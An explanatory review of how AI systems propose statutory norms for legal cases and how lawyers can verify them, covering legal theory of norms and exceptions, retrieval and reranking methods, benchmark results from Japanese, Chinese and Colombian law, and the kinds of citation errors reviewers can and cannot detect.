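# Can Lawyers Verify Legal Norms Proposed by AI? The Design and Evaluation of Human-in-the-Loop Legal Systems

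## What is a machine-proposed legal norm, and what does checking it involve?

A machine-proposed legal norm is a rule of law that an AI system proposes as governing a particular set of facts. Most such systems now run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text. A user describes a case, such as a landlord keeping the deposit after a tenant moves out. The system returns one or more provisions, the numbered articles or sections of a statute, usually with a reason for each. A legally trained reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects the proposal.

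The choice of a rule often decides the case, which makes that review important. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, distinguish legal tasks, such as finding the statutes relevant to a dispute, from legal judgments, such as concluding that a client is liable. Proposing a norm falls between the two. It looks like a research task, but a reviewer who accepts the proposed norm has already made much of the judgment. Koenecke and colleagues count verifying outputs among the three main technical challenges for legal AI. They also point out that legal texts depend on one another, so the meaning of a term in a statute may depend on how a government agency interpreted it years before.

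### Provisions, norms and elements

Legal theorists distinguish the text of the law from the rules that readers derive from it. *Enactment, provision, norm* (Grabowski, 2009) defines a provision as the basic unit of a legal text, usually a sentence with its own name. It defines a legal norm as a general rule that orders or prohibits specific actions in specific circumstances. Readers reconstruct norms by interpreting provisions. Most norms are spread across several provisions, which Polish scholars call fragmentation. A single provision also often yields several norms, which they call condensation.

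The Massachusetts statute on tenants' deposits, *Mass. General Laws c.186 § 15B*, illustrates both. Under subsection (4), a landlord must return the deposit within thirty days of the end of the tenancy, may deduct for unpaid rent and damage, and must give the tenant a sworn, itemised list of any damage. Under subsection (6), a landlord who misses the thirty days forfeits the right to keep any of the money, and under subsection (7), the tenant can recover three times the amount, with interest. Anyone who wants to state the rule "a landlord who keeps a deposit too long owes triple" has to combine all three subsections.

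Legal text also has to be interpreted. The legal theorist Riccardo Guastini observes in *Two conceptions of norms* (2018) that an ambiguous sentence can express several meanings and that several sentences can express the same meaning. So a system that returns the right article number has not yet stated a norm. It still has to make a statement about the norm's scope, conditions or consequences, which *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) calls a legal proposition.

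The conditions of a norm are called its elements, and the legal consequence follows only if the facts meet all of them. Lawyers traditionally describe this as a syllogism, with the norm as the major premise, the facts as the minor premise and the legal consequence as the conclusion. German law schools teach students to write out the reasoning in four steps, which Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, use to grade language models' answers. The writer names the norm to be examined, interprets its elements, connects the facts of the case to each element (a step called *Subsumtion*) and states the result. Nagl and colleagues consider only the written form specific to Germany, and say the same reasoning underlies the application of statutes across civil-law countries, where the analysis is based on codes rather than precedents. They also warn that fluent prose can hide a missing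 *Subsumtion*, when an answer names the norm and states the result without connecting them to the facts.

### Exceptions

The syllogism makes legal rules look more final than they are. In a draft on defeasible reasoning, meaning reasoning that further information can overturn, the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor writes a typical legal rule as

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇒ Q

where P₁ to Pₙ are the elements, Q is the consequence, and the arrow means "then presumably". In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Here it may not. Sartor's example is a simplified version of the Italian rules on civil liability. Someone who culpably damages another's property is presumably liable. A person who lacked mental capacity at the time is presumably not liable. But the incapacity rule does not apply to people who brought the incapacity on themselves, for example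 by taking illegal drugs, and so liability returns.

Such exceptions can work in two ways. The incapacity rule supports the opposite conclusion, that the person is not liable, and takes priority. The rule about self-inflicted incapacity stops the incapacity rule from applying, without itself supporting any conclusion about liability.

A drafter could always write an exception as a negative element, as in "if P, and not E, then Q", and philosophers of law have argued for decades over whether exceptions are anything more than that. According to *Allowing for Exceptions*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Luís Duarte d'Almeida, H. L. A. Hart seems in 1949 to have thought exceptions an independent and important phenomenon, while d'Almeida argues that nobody can tell a rule from its exceptions without asking who bears the burden of proof. This matters to a reviewer because,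 where the burden lies on the other party, a claimant can establish every element of a rule without mentioning the exception. A list of elements can therefore be complete and still leave the exception out.

The pattern is also very common. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for statutes and designs it around the default case followed by exceptions, which the paper treats as the core of legal logic. Software that converts statutes into code has trouble with this pattern. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) describes how free-form parsers often treat exceptions as optional modifiers, so a limit on the rule's scope can disappear from the resulting program without warning.

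### Choosing a norm and applying a known one

Checking legal AI can mean two different jobs. In one, the law is settled beforehand and only the facts are in question. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, the Default Assistant, built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a company that has bought consumer debts sues and the debtor never responds, the company may ask for a default judgment, and court staff must confirm that the papers meet the requirements of California law. Legal experts and court staff listed seven requirements in advance, so no one has to ask which statute governs during the review. The assistant reads the file, which averages about 55 pages, recommends a finding on each requirement and cites the lines or tables that support it. A member of staff can then open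 the cited page and check whether, say, the date of the last payment is there.

German law exam candidates have to find nearly all of the governing law themselves. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) collects 81 practice cases in public law with model solutions. On average, the facts of a case cite about 4 different statutory provisions, while the model solution cites about 52, spread over some twelve law books.

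A proposed norm answers a problem of this second sort, where a citation to the source helps the checker much less. The quotation proves that the provision exists and how it is worded, but not that it was the right provision to quote. For the same reason, a good result with a tool like the Default Assistant does not carry over to a tool that picks the law, even if the screens look alike and the same lawyer uses both.

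### The four checks

A reviewer must answer four questions about a proposed norm. The following example, whose statute and facts are invented, helps to distinguish them.

Article 10 requires a landlord to return a tenant's deposit within 30 days of the end of the letting. Article 11 allows the landlord to make deductions, but only if he sends the tenant an itemised list within 14 days. Article 12 excludes lettings of under three months from these rules. A tenant rented a flat for ten weeks and moved out. The 30 days have passed, and the landlord has kept the whole deposit and sent no list. The system proposes Article 10, with the explanation that the landlord must return the money.

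| Check | What the reviewer asks | Result for Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a provision, and was it in force at the relevant time? | Passes |
| Content | Does it say what the system claims? | Passes |
| Fit | Do the facts meet each of its elements? | Seems to pass |
| Displacement | Does another provision exclude or override it? | Fails, because of Article 12 |

The reviewer opens the statute and finds that Article 10 is in force and requires the deposit to be returned within 30 days, as the system claimed. There was a letting, the tenant paid a deposit, the letting ended, and the 30 days passed without the money being returned, so every element seems to be met. A conscientious reviewer may also read Article 11, but that makes matters worse because it makes the proposal look stronger. The landlord sent no list, so under that article he may deduct nothing.

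Only Article 12 defeats it. The facts included the length of the letting, but nothing in Article 10 makes the length relevant, so a reviewer checking the elements of Article 10 has no reason to look at it again. In Grabowski's terms, the system found a true provision and mistook it for the whole norm, part of which was in Article 12.

Finding Article 12 also does not settle who gets the money. Article 12 is an exception that stops Article 10 from applying, but it gives the landlord no right to keep the deposit. The lease or general contract law may well require him to return it. A reviewer who rejects Article 10 therefore still has to choose a norm, and one who changes the proposal to "the tenant has no claim" introduces a new mistake.

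Exceptions can be just as hard to find in real statutes. The Massachusetts deposit law also excludes short lettings, but the exclusion is in subsection (9), the last line of a long section. The state's guide, *Massachusetts law about tenants security deposits*, tells readers to find it "at the bottom". The exclusion applies only if the letting lasts one hundred days or less and is for a vacation or recreational purpose. The deposit rules therefore don't cover a ten-week holiday let, but do cover a ten-week let to someone with a summer job. After finding the exception, the reviewer must check whether it applies and then whether anything displaces it.

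The checks differ in when a reviewer can stop. A reviewer can settle existence and content by reading one provision in an up-to-date text, although facts that predate an amendment may call for the earlier wording. Amendments to the Massachusetts section, for example, took effect on August 1, 2025. Checking fit takes legal judgment, but the list of elements is finite. The search for a displacing provision has no such limit, because the provision may not exist and nobody has identified where it would be. In practice, lawyers rely on their knowledge of the field, read the articles on a statute's scope and consult commentaries, and they stop when they judge that they have looked enough.

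Some systems already build part of this division into their design. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of errors made by legal AI agents, includes instructions for a verifying agent with one tool for confirming what an article contains and another for checking whether the law applies to the facts. No tool is expressly for finding exceptions, though the applicability check may be meant to cover them. By contrast, *Legal-R1* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidate provisions by their legal role, and exception clauses are one of those roles. Other workflows leave the checking to people. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model identified the relevant parts of the European data protection regulation and drafted if-then rules from them for experts to review. The faults it found included simplifications and additions that changed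 the scope of key terms.

A high score on one check is weak evidence about the others. Xu and colleagues gave language models paragraphs from judgments of the European Union's highest court and asked them to state the norms in those paragraphs. Two legally trained annotators rated 100 of these statements for fidelity to the source, and the average was 2.95 on a scale of 1 to 3. That is an impressive result for content, but the models were given the right paragraph, and no one checked whether it governed a new set of facts.

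### Why "a human checks it" needs evidence

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, sorts the mistakes in AI-assisted legal drafting into two kinds. An error of commission is a mistake in what the output says, such as an invented citation or a misstated rule. An error of omission is the absence of something that should be there, such as the exception in Article 12. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes the filings that have brought sanctions on lawyers since late 2022 as citing authorities that do not exist or do not support the point made. These are errors of commission, and checks of existence and content would expose them. Nothing in the output reveals an omission, and Williams concludes that the only way to find one is to redo the work that the tool was meant to save. That is a little too strong for the invented Article 12 example, where turning one page would be enough to find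 the exception, but it holds for a reviewer who reads only what the system has supplied.

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without giving enough weight to evidence against it. Worledge and colleagues consider it most damaging when people accept a wrong recommendation on a question they would have answered correctly alone. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, rather than trusting or distrusting them all.

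Courts and professional bodies commonly respond to the risk by requiring human review. Whether that review works has to be tested, even when the reviewers have legal training. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. They found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases, inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum in 10%, and errors that called for amended papers in 32%. The researchers estimated that the court's attorneys had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The audit's findings are themselves uncertain, because it treated the majority view of three law-student annotators as correct, and the annotators agreed only moderately on some requirements. Still, the attorneys had an easier job than reviewers of machine-proposed norms, because the law was fixed in advance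 and they only had to check the facts.

A written duty to verify is no better as proof. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi in which a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though his firm's policy required independent verification of an AI tool's output. A high acceptance rate is ambiguous too, because it may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Williams treats two rates as evidence of appropriate reliance, namely how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Measuring either rate requires knowing which proposals were wrong, and to identify a missing exception, a lawyer must work through the case without the machine's answer.

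## How do systems find provisions and connect them to facts?

A system that proposes legal norms usually starts by searching a database of statutes for relevant provisions. It passes the best matches to a language model, which writes the proposal. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The alternative is to let the model name provisions from memory. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents an open model for Japanese law, compares the model's accuracy with and without search on 511 true-or-false statements about the Japanese Civil Code. The model was right 65% of the time from memory, where guessing would give about 50%, and 80% of the time when a search supplied articles.

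A typical system turns the facts into a query, collects candidate provisions, ranks them and discards the weaker ones. Some systems also follow cross-references or use the structure of the legal code, and a few skip the search and generate the article's identifier directly. Early mistakes are hard to repair. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* that reordering the candidates cannot bring back a statute that the first search missed.

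### From facts to a query

People describe events, while statutes use abstract categories. Tu and colleagues give the example of a worker who writes that an employer did not pay for overtime. The system has to connect this to the rules on working-hours regimes and overtime compensation, although the worker used none of the statutory terms. *LegalMALR* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder question, which is about necessity, a defence in criminal law, but seems to concern wildlife protection or food safety. The defence depends on conditions the question leaves out, such as imminent danger.

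Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite the question before the search. In Li and colleagues' system, a planning step chooses among five kinds of rewrite: putting colloquial language into legal terms, stating conditions that the question left implicit, splitting the question into several, asking for procedural or supporting provisions, and repairing a question that mixes up fields of law. The system searches with the new wording, adds the results to a pool, and then either rewrites again or stops. On average, it searches about twice per question and ends with about 14 articles.

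Rewriting makes the results less predictable. Li and colleagues ran an early version eight times on each question. The best of the eight runs found 87% of the relevant articles on average and the worst found 75%, so the same facts could produce noticeably different lists. Further training that rewarded the system for finding more of the relevant articles improved the average result.

A rewrite can also lose a decisive fact. In the deposit example, a model might turn the tenant's story into "landlord's duty to return a deposit after the end of a letting". That is good legal language, but it leaves out the ten weeks, the only fact that points to Article 12.

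### Searching by words and by meaning

The older search method matches words. The standard formula, BM25, scores an article higher the more of the query's words it contains, gives extra weight to words that are rare in the code, and adjusts for long articles. Japanese puts no spaces between words, so they are awkward to count. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting*, avoid the problem by cutting the text into overlapping pairs of characters. The four-character term for the commencement of guardianship becomes three pairs, and the search looks for articles with the same pairs.

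Word matching fails when the question and the statute use different words for the same thing. Embedding search addresses this with an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes the articles' vectors in advance, then computes the query's vector and returns the articles whose vectors are closest to it. Developers train the model on questions paired with relevant articles, bringing the vectors of each pair together and pushing the vectors of irrelevant articles away from the question's. In *Finding the Law*, Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2023) took some of the irrelevant articles from the top results of a word search, so the model had to learn to separate articles that share vocabulary but answer different questions.

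How much embeddings help depends on the law and the questions. Louis and colleagues tested searches on about 1,100 questions on Belgian law and some 22,600 articles from 32 codes. The first hundred results contained 49% of the relevant articles with a word search and 83% with their best plain embedding model. In the Japanese system of Alshehri and colleagues, the searches found between 94% and 98% of the relevant articles, and two of the three versions matched characters instead of using embeddings. The Japanese code is much smaller, and the questions came from a bar exam, so they probably used the statute's vocabulary.

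### How to score a list of provisions

Precision is the share of the returned provisions that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant provisions that the system returns. A common way to combine them in legal search is F2, which gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

Suppose two articles are relevant to a case, and a system returns five articles, including one of the two. Precision is 1/5, or 0.2, and recall is 1/2, or 0.5. F2 is then 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.38. If the five articles include both relevant ones, precision rises to 0.4, recall to 1, and F2 to 2 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.77.

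The more familiar F1 score weights precision and recall equally, and the choice between the two scores can change which system looks better:

| List returned, when two articles are relevant | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five articles, one relevant | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Five articles, both relevant | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| One article, relevant | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

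The single correct article scores higher on F1, and the longer list that contains both scores higher on F2. F2 is the better guide for a system whose output a lawyer will check, because the lawyer can read and discard the three irrelevant articles in a few minutes but can't tell from the one-article list that a second article is missing.

Even recall treats all missing provisions alike. In the deposit example, a list with Articles 10 and 11 has a precision of 1 and a recall of two thirds. These scores look respectable, but the missing Article 12 defeats the proposal. Recall also depends on whether the test's author marked Article 12 as relevant, and experts may disagree about that.

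Researchers often report recall for only the first ten results, so it cannot reach 100% when more than ten provisions apply. The model solutions to the German exam cases that Zubaer and colleagues collected cite about 52 provisions on average, so a list of ten could contain at most about a fifth of them.

### Reranking and filtering

An embedding model processes the question and the article separately and compares the results. A reranker processes them together, so it can take account of how a condition in the article relates to a specific fact. This is slower, so systems use it only on the candidates from the first search. When Li and colleagues replaced a small reranker with a large commercial language model, keeping the same 60 candidates for each question, recall in the first ten results rose from 0.72 to 0.81 on a public set of Chinese questions.

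Reranking reorders the list, but someone still has to decide where to cut it off. Results from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing, show how much the cutoff matters. In its 2026 statute task, entrants received 82 statements from the Japanese bar exam. For each statement, they had to say whether it was correct and return the articles that settled it from 725 articles of the Civil Code. According to Yoshioka's *Overview of COLIEE 2024 Japanese Statute Law Tasks*, someone with legal training decides which articles count as relevant.

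*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which judged 78 of the 82 statements correctly. The system took the 20 articles closest in meaning to the statement, reranked them and passed them to a language model. Its recall was 1.0 but its F2 was only 0.22, which implies that about one in twenty of the articles it kept was relevant. Ngo and colleagues explain that the model kept articles that gave background, even when the answer did not depend on them. Another entry, JNLP1, also had a recall of 1.0, but its F2 was 0.78, which implies that about two in five of its articles were relevant. It judged 74 statements correctly and came second.

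The competition ranked entries by correct answers. A lawyer checking the articles would probably prefer JNLP1 because its lists were just as complete and far shorter.

Irrelevant articles can mislead language models as well. Alshehri and colleagues combined the votes of nine models and won a companion task in which the organisers supplied the right articles. With search results instead, the same nine models got 71 statements right, while a single strong model got 75. Alshehri and colleagues attribute the lower score to irrelevant articles that confused the weaker models, whose votes then counted against the stronger ones.

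The winning entry gave 78 correct answers, and a version without reranking gave 73. Ngo and colleagues credit reranking with the gain, but the two versions also used different language models, so either change could explain it. The competition excluded models released after 15 July 2025, and the strongest current models would probably score higher.

### Results on Chinese statutes

The Japanese task covers one code and uses exam statements. Recent Chinese work is closer to what a legal adviser faces, with everyday questions and tens of thousands of articles from many laws. Li and colleagues tested their full system on two collections. STARD is a public set of questions from people without legal training, which average 1.8 relevant articles each. CSAID is a set of 118 difficult questions that Li and colleagues gathered themselves: 60 from users of a commercial legal service, 30 from legal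 researchers and 28 from reported failures of an existing search product. These average 7.2 relevant articles each.

| Test | Articles searched | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE 2026, entry by Ngo and colleagues | 725 | 82 | Recall 1.00, F2 0.22 |
| COLIEE 2026, JNLP1 | 725 | 82 | Recall 1.00, F2 0.78 |
| STARD, system by Li and colleagues | 55,348 | 309 | Recall 0.82 in the first ten |
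| CSAID, system by Li and colleagues | 79,055 | 118 | Recall 0.68 in the first ten |

On STARD, plain word matching had a recall of 0.39, and a standard combination of embedding search and a small reranker had 0.76. The added rewriting and the larger reranker raised recall by about another six percentage points.

The CSAID result matters more for reviewers. For 117 of the 118 questions, the first ten results included at least one relevant article, but on average they missed about a third of the relevant articles. A reviewer will nearly always find something relevant in such a list, which makes it easy to assume that the list is complete. The collection is deliberately hard, and ordinary questions should give better results, but lawyers are more likely to need help with hard questions.

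### Cross-references and the structure of a code

Many statutory articles cite others by number, but a search for similar text does not follow these citations. The system that Alshehri and colleagues built therefore scans each article it has found for citations and adds the cited articles to the list, which typically grows from ten candidates to between 11 and 17. This can add an article that has no wording in common with the query, such as a general rule that a more specific article relies on.

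The method only follows citations from the article it finds to other articles, so it can miss exceptions, which often cite a rule without being cited by it. In the deposit example, Article 12 refers to the deposit rules, but Article 10 does not mention Article 12. To find Article 12, a system that starts from Article 10 would need an index of incoming references or would have to fetch the neighbouring articles too. If the exception is in the same section as the rule, as in the Massachusetts deposit law, returning the whole section is enough. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) used this approach in a test on US state law. The system searched short passages and then gave the language model the full section around each match.

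Lawyers can also use the layout of the code to find neighbouring provisions. Louis and colleagues asked several legal experts to find the articles that answered questions about Belgian law. The researchers deliberately chose experts unfamiliar with that law, who could not rely on memory to find the articles.

The experts first decided whether a question belonged to public law, which concerns the state and society as a whole, or to private law, which concerns individuals, families and businesses. This ruled out many of the codes. They then identified the field, such as contract law, and the sub-field, such as tenancy law, which left a small set of possible codes. They opened the table of contents of one of them and worked down from books to titles, chapters and sections, skipping any branch whose heading did not fit. They read individual articles only after this narrowing. When a branch contained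 nothing relevant, they went back up a level and tried another.

Louis and colleagues describe how the experts worked only briefly, and do not report how many there were, how long they took or how often they found the right articles. Their description still suggests a useful way to check a machine's proposal. A lawyer who works down through the headings passes the chapter on scope and sees the articles on either side of the one that seems to apply, context that a ranked list removes. This search also does not depend on the system's query, so a fact that the query left out can still lead the lawyer to the right place.

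Louis and colleagues then built the structure into their search. They represented the codes as a tree of headings and articles and used a neural network to add information from the surrounding tree to each article's vector. Recall in the first hundred results rose only slightly, from 83% to 84%, but mean average precision, which is higher when relevant articles appear near the top, rose from 35 to 47 out of 100. So the structure mainly helped the system to rank relevant articles that it was already finding.

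### Models that generate article identifiers

Tu and colleagues replace the search with a model that produces the identifier of the relevant article directly from the question. An ordinary article number contains little information about the article's content, so they built longer identifiers from seven parts, including the branch of law, the type of provision, the people or things involved and a short summary. The identifier for an article on defective products, for example, starts with civil and commercial law and ends with a summary of liability for product defects.

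The model learned to produce each article's identifier from the article's text, from ten machine-written questions per article, and from real questions with known answers. When the model generates an identifier, the software allows only sequences that match an article in the collection, so the model cannot invent an article. This removes the need to check that the article exists, to the extent that the collection is up to date, but the model can still choose an article that does not apply.

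On STARD's 55,348 articles, the new model's first three results contained a relevant article for about 52% of the questions, compared with 47% for an embedding model trained on the same data. Extending the list to twenty results raised the new model's figure only to 55%, so reading further down the list rarely helped. With random numbers in place of the elaborate identifiers, the model still reached almost 52% in the first three results. Training on real questions mattered far more, and without it the figure fell to 37%.

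These scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the two papers report different figures even for BM25 on STARD. The design also has a practical drawback: the model needs further training when the law changes, because it stores information about the articles in its parameters, whereas a search system can replace the text in its database.

### Which version applies, and to whom

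A provision can match the facts closely and still be the wrong one because the legislature has repealed it or it applies to another region or group of people. Similarity is a poor way to detect these errors, since two versions of a rule may differ by a single date and neighbouring cities may issue almost identical notices.

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2027) describes DeepKnown, a commercial Chinese system. When a document enters the database, the system records who issued it, when it took effect, which documents it replaces, and the region, period and group of people it covers. A language model helps to extract these details, and people review them. When a question arrives, the system excludes documents that are out of force or do not cover the case before it ranks the rest, and only the remaining documents can support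 the answer. If they are insufficient, the system relaxes the conditions one at a time, and if that fails, it states what information is missing.

Wang and colleagues use separate records rather than the simpler design of adding a line such as "replaced in 2024" to the text and relying on the language model to take it into account. They chose this partly because a later document often shows that an earlier one is out of date. The system then only has to add a link between the two, whereas notes in the text would require it to process the older document again.

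If a system strictly excludes documents by details such as date or region, an error in those details can remove the correct document, and a reviewer who sees only the remaining documents has no sign of the mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude a document only when the system's confidence in its details is high enough. Otherwise, the details affect only the ranking.

Their 2026 evaluation compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search, which answers questions about documents that customers upload. Both systems received about 73,000 documents, mostly administrative notices and similar material rather than statutes, and answered 200 questions. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and the Google service scored 88.1, a difference of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8). Some of the Google service's mistakes involved scope. For example, when asked about a prefecture's affordable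 housing targets, it cited 35 documents and gave county-level figures that did not match the targets for the whole prefecture.

Employees of the company that develops DeepKnown wrote the paper. The test does not isolate the effect of the version and scope rules, because the two systems also used different language models, search methods and answer formats. The result therefore supports the product as a whole more than any one part of its design. A language model graded most of the answers. Fixed rules scored eight of the Google service's answers as zero, six because they were empty and two because they had no citation. These zeros account for up to four points of the 9.6-point difference between the systems.

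Older facts may call for an earlier version of a statute than the one in force today, so the system must work out the relevant date from the facts before it excludes anything.

### From the provision to a conclusion

Once the system has found provisions, the language model compares their conditions with the facts and writes a conclusion. Some systems also quote the source for the reviewer or convert the provision into executable rules. The model can still make mistakes when the search succeeds. Given the correct articles, *XLaw-JP-27B* misjudged about one statement in five, almost the same proportion as with its own search results. A stronger system, built around the nine models that Alshehri and colleagues combined, judged 79 of 82 statements correctly when the COLIEE organisers supplied the articles.

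The model may also rely on the wrong provision when the right one is available. Hariri and Ho asked language models yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in US states, gave them five sections of law for each question and asked them to cite the most relevant. In the 30 answers they checked by hand, the right section was among the five in 93% of cases, but the models cited it in only 73%. The sample is small, and current error rates may well be lower because the models date from 2024. A reviewer can correct this kind of mistake more easily than a failed search, provided that the system shows all the sections it found, not only the one it cited.

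Hariri and Ho also saw models give the correct answer while citing the wrong section. A test that scores only the final answer would count those cases as successes, even though a lawyer defending the conclusion would be relying on the wrong law.

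## How can a proposed norm be wrong, and which errors can a reviewer see?

The best-known mistakes in AI-assisted legal work are invented court decisions. Lawyers and researchers call them hallucinations, a term that also covers other false statements a model presents as fact. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest form of the problem. A real citation can fail too, because the authority has to support the particular claim and be right for the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. The paper also treats omitted authority as a failure.

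### Six kinds of error

| Error | What the reviewer must do to find it | Sign of it in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The norm does not exist | Look up the number in an official source | Yes: the lookup fails |
| A real norm does not support the claim | Read the provision and compare it with the claim | Partly: the claim and the citation are both there to compare |
| Missed element | List the conditions in the provision and match each to a fact | Partly: the explanation skips a condition |
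| Outdated version | Work out the relevant date and find the text in force then | Usually none |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Work out whose law governs and whether the norm belongs to it | Sometimes: the name of the court or code |
| Missed exception | Search other provisions and case law | None |

Invented norms are the easiest to find, and software can check for them. Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, has a free service that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the organisation's own guide, points out that the service does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for, so someone still has to read the case.

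Errors in case citations are often easier to detect than errors in statute citations. A US case citation contains the parties' names as well as a volume and page or a database number, so its parts can contradict each other. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a filing in which the database number given for a Pennsylvania decision belonged to a federal case from New York. An article number alone has nothing to check it against. If a system cites Article 28 instead of Article 29, the reviewer finds a real article and has to read it to discover the mistake.

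A proposed norm can cite the right provision and still omit one of its conditions. For example, the Massachusetts exclusion for short lettings has a hundred-day limit and also requires a holiday purpose, but an explanation that mentions only the limit can sound complete. The reviewer finds the omission by listing the conditions from the provision itself rather than from the system's summary.

Outdated law is harder to spot, because the old rule was once correct and many judgments apply it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI systems on 60 contract disputes adapted from Indian cases. Ten concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract, and the effects of a 2018 amendment. Judges previously had discretion to refuse such an order, but since the amendment they must grant it, with some exceptions. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) decided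 seven of the ten correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On twenty disputes about older points of contract law, all three were right 80% to 100% of the time. Ten cases are too few to rank the systems. Access to current sources did not remove the problem, since Perplexity searches the web before it answers.

The systems' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Each rated its certainty from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a rating of at least 9 in 19 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in 9 and ChatGPT in 4. The prompt told them to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings. Some of the law was also unsettled. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the amendment did not apply retrospectively, then recalled that judgment in 2024, so even a reviewer with both versions of the statute could not be sure which one governed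 an older contract.

A norm from the wrong jurisdiction may be a real rule, accurately described. In Lifetime Well's dispute with IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight faulty uses of authority in one motion, including authorities from irrelevant jurisdictions, authorities that did not support the claim and inaccurate quotations. Before acting, the court waited for a response from opposing counsel, who had every reason to attack the motion. Their response flagged only one of the eight problems, a quotation, though they may have noticed more than they mentioned.

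To find a missed exception, a reviewer may have to look in a different code. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about Article 1324 of Colombia's Commercial Code, which gives a commercial agent a payment when the contract ends. Suppose an agent who waived this payment in the contract now claims it, and a system proposes Article 1324. The article exists, the system describes it correctly, and the agent's contract has ended. But the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the parties may waive the payment if they act in good faith and the contract is otherwise valid. The court relied partly on the Civil Code's general rules on waiving rights. A reviewer who reads only Article 1324 would probably approve the proposal.

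### How often are cited norms real but wrong?

Manrique and colleagues' study is a rare attempt to measure these errors on a large scale in a civil-law country. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,042 questions in ten areas of Colombian law, and three specialist evaluators reviewed the questions. They comprise 305 multiple-choice questions, 682 short-answer questions, and 55 case problems requiring a full legal analysis. Fifteen models answered all of them from memory, without web access or other tools.

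Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the multiple-choice questions, getting 90.5% right, while the weakest model got 57.7%. The models did much worse on written answers, and none averaged more than 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with an expert's answer.

The researchers then examined the citations in the answers to 350 of the written questions. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades answers in place of a human expert, classified every cited norm that had a number. There were 5,140 such citations:

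| Judge's classification | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% | 2,730 |
| Real norm that does not support the claim | 45.2% | 2,320 |
| Norm that does not exist | 1.6% | 80 |

Models varied widely around this average. GPT-5.4 cited the correct norm 90.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, a smaller open model from NVIDIA. Weaker models also invented norms more often, with the highest rate, 5.8%, coming from Amazon's Nova Lite.

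Suppose a law firm installs software that removes every citation to a non-existent norm and no others. Wrong citations of both kinds make up 46.8% of the total, and the software removes 1.6 percentage points of that, or about 3% of the errors. Of the citations that remain, 45.9% are still wrong. The firm could truthfully advertise that every norm its system cites is real, but its lawyers would have almost as much checking to do as before.

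This pattern probably arises because codes number their articles consecutively, so an incorrectly recalled number usually belongs to another article. Consistent with this, four of the ten lowest-scoring written questions asked which article of a 2022 statute on conciliation, a form of settlement outside court, contained a particular rule. The correct answer to one was Article 28, and the models' average score on it was 0.09 out of 1. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models' recall of Colombian legal texts is approximate rather than exact.

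### Did the LLM judge grade correctly?

The citation figures depend on the LLM judge. To check its scores, a legal expert and two students scored 323 of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models. The students also looked up each cited norm.

The team and the judge agreed 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that allows for chance, was 0.88. In every disagreement, the team found a citation problem in an answer that the judge considered free of one, which suggests that the judge was, if anything, too lenient about citations. The comparison covered whole answers, so it does not directly confirm the percentages for individual citations.

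The judge was too strict on overall quality. Its average score was 2.32 out of 5, against 2.85 for the team, and it rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, against the team's 41.8%. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the team did, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). Its grades are therefore good evidence of which model is better, though they are a poor measure of how useful any of the models would be to a lawyer.

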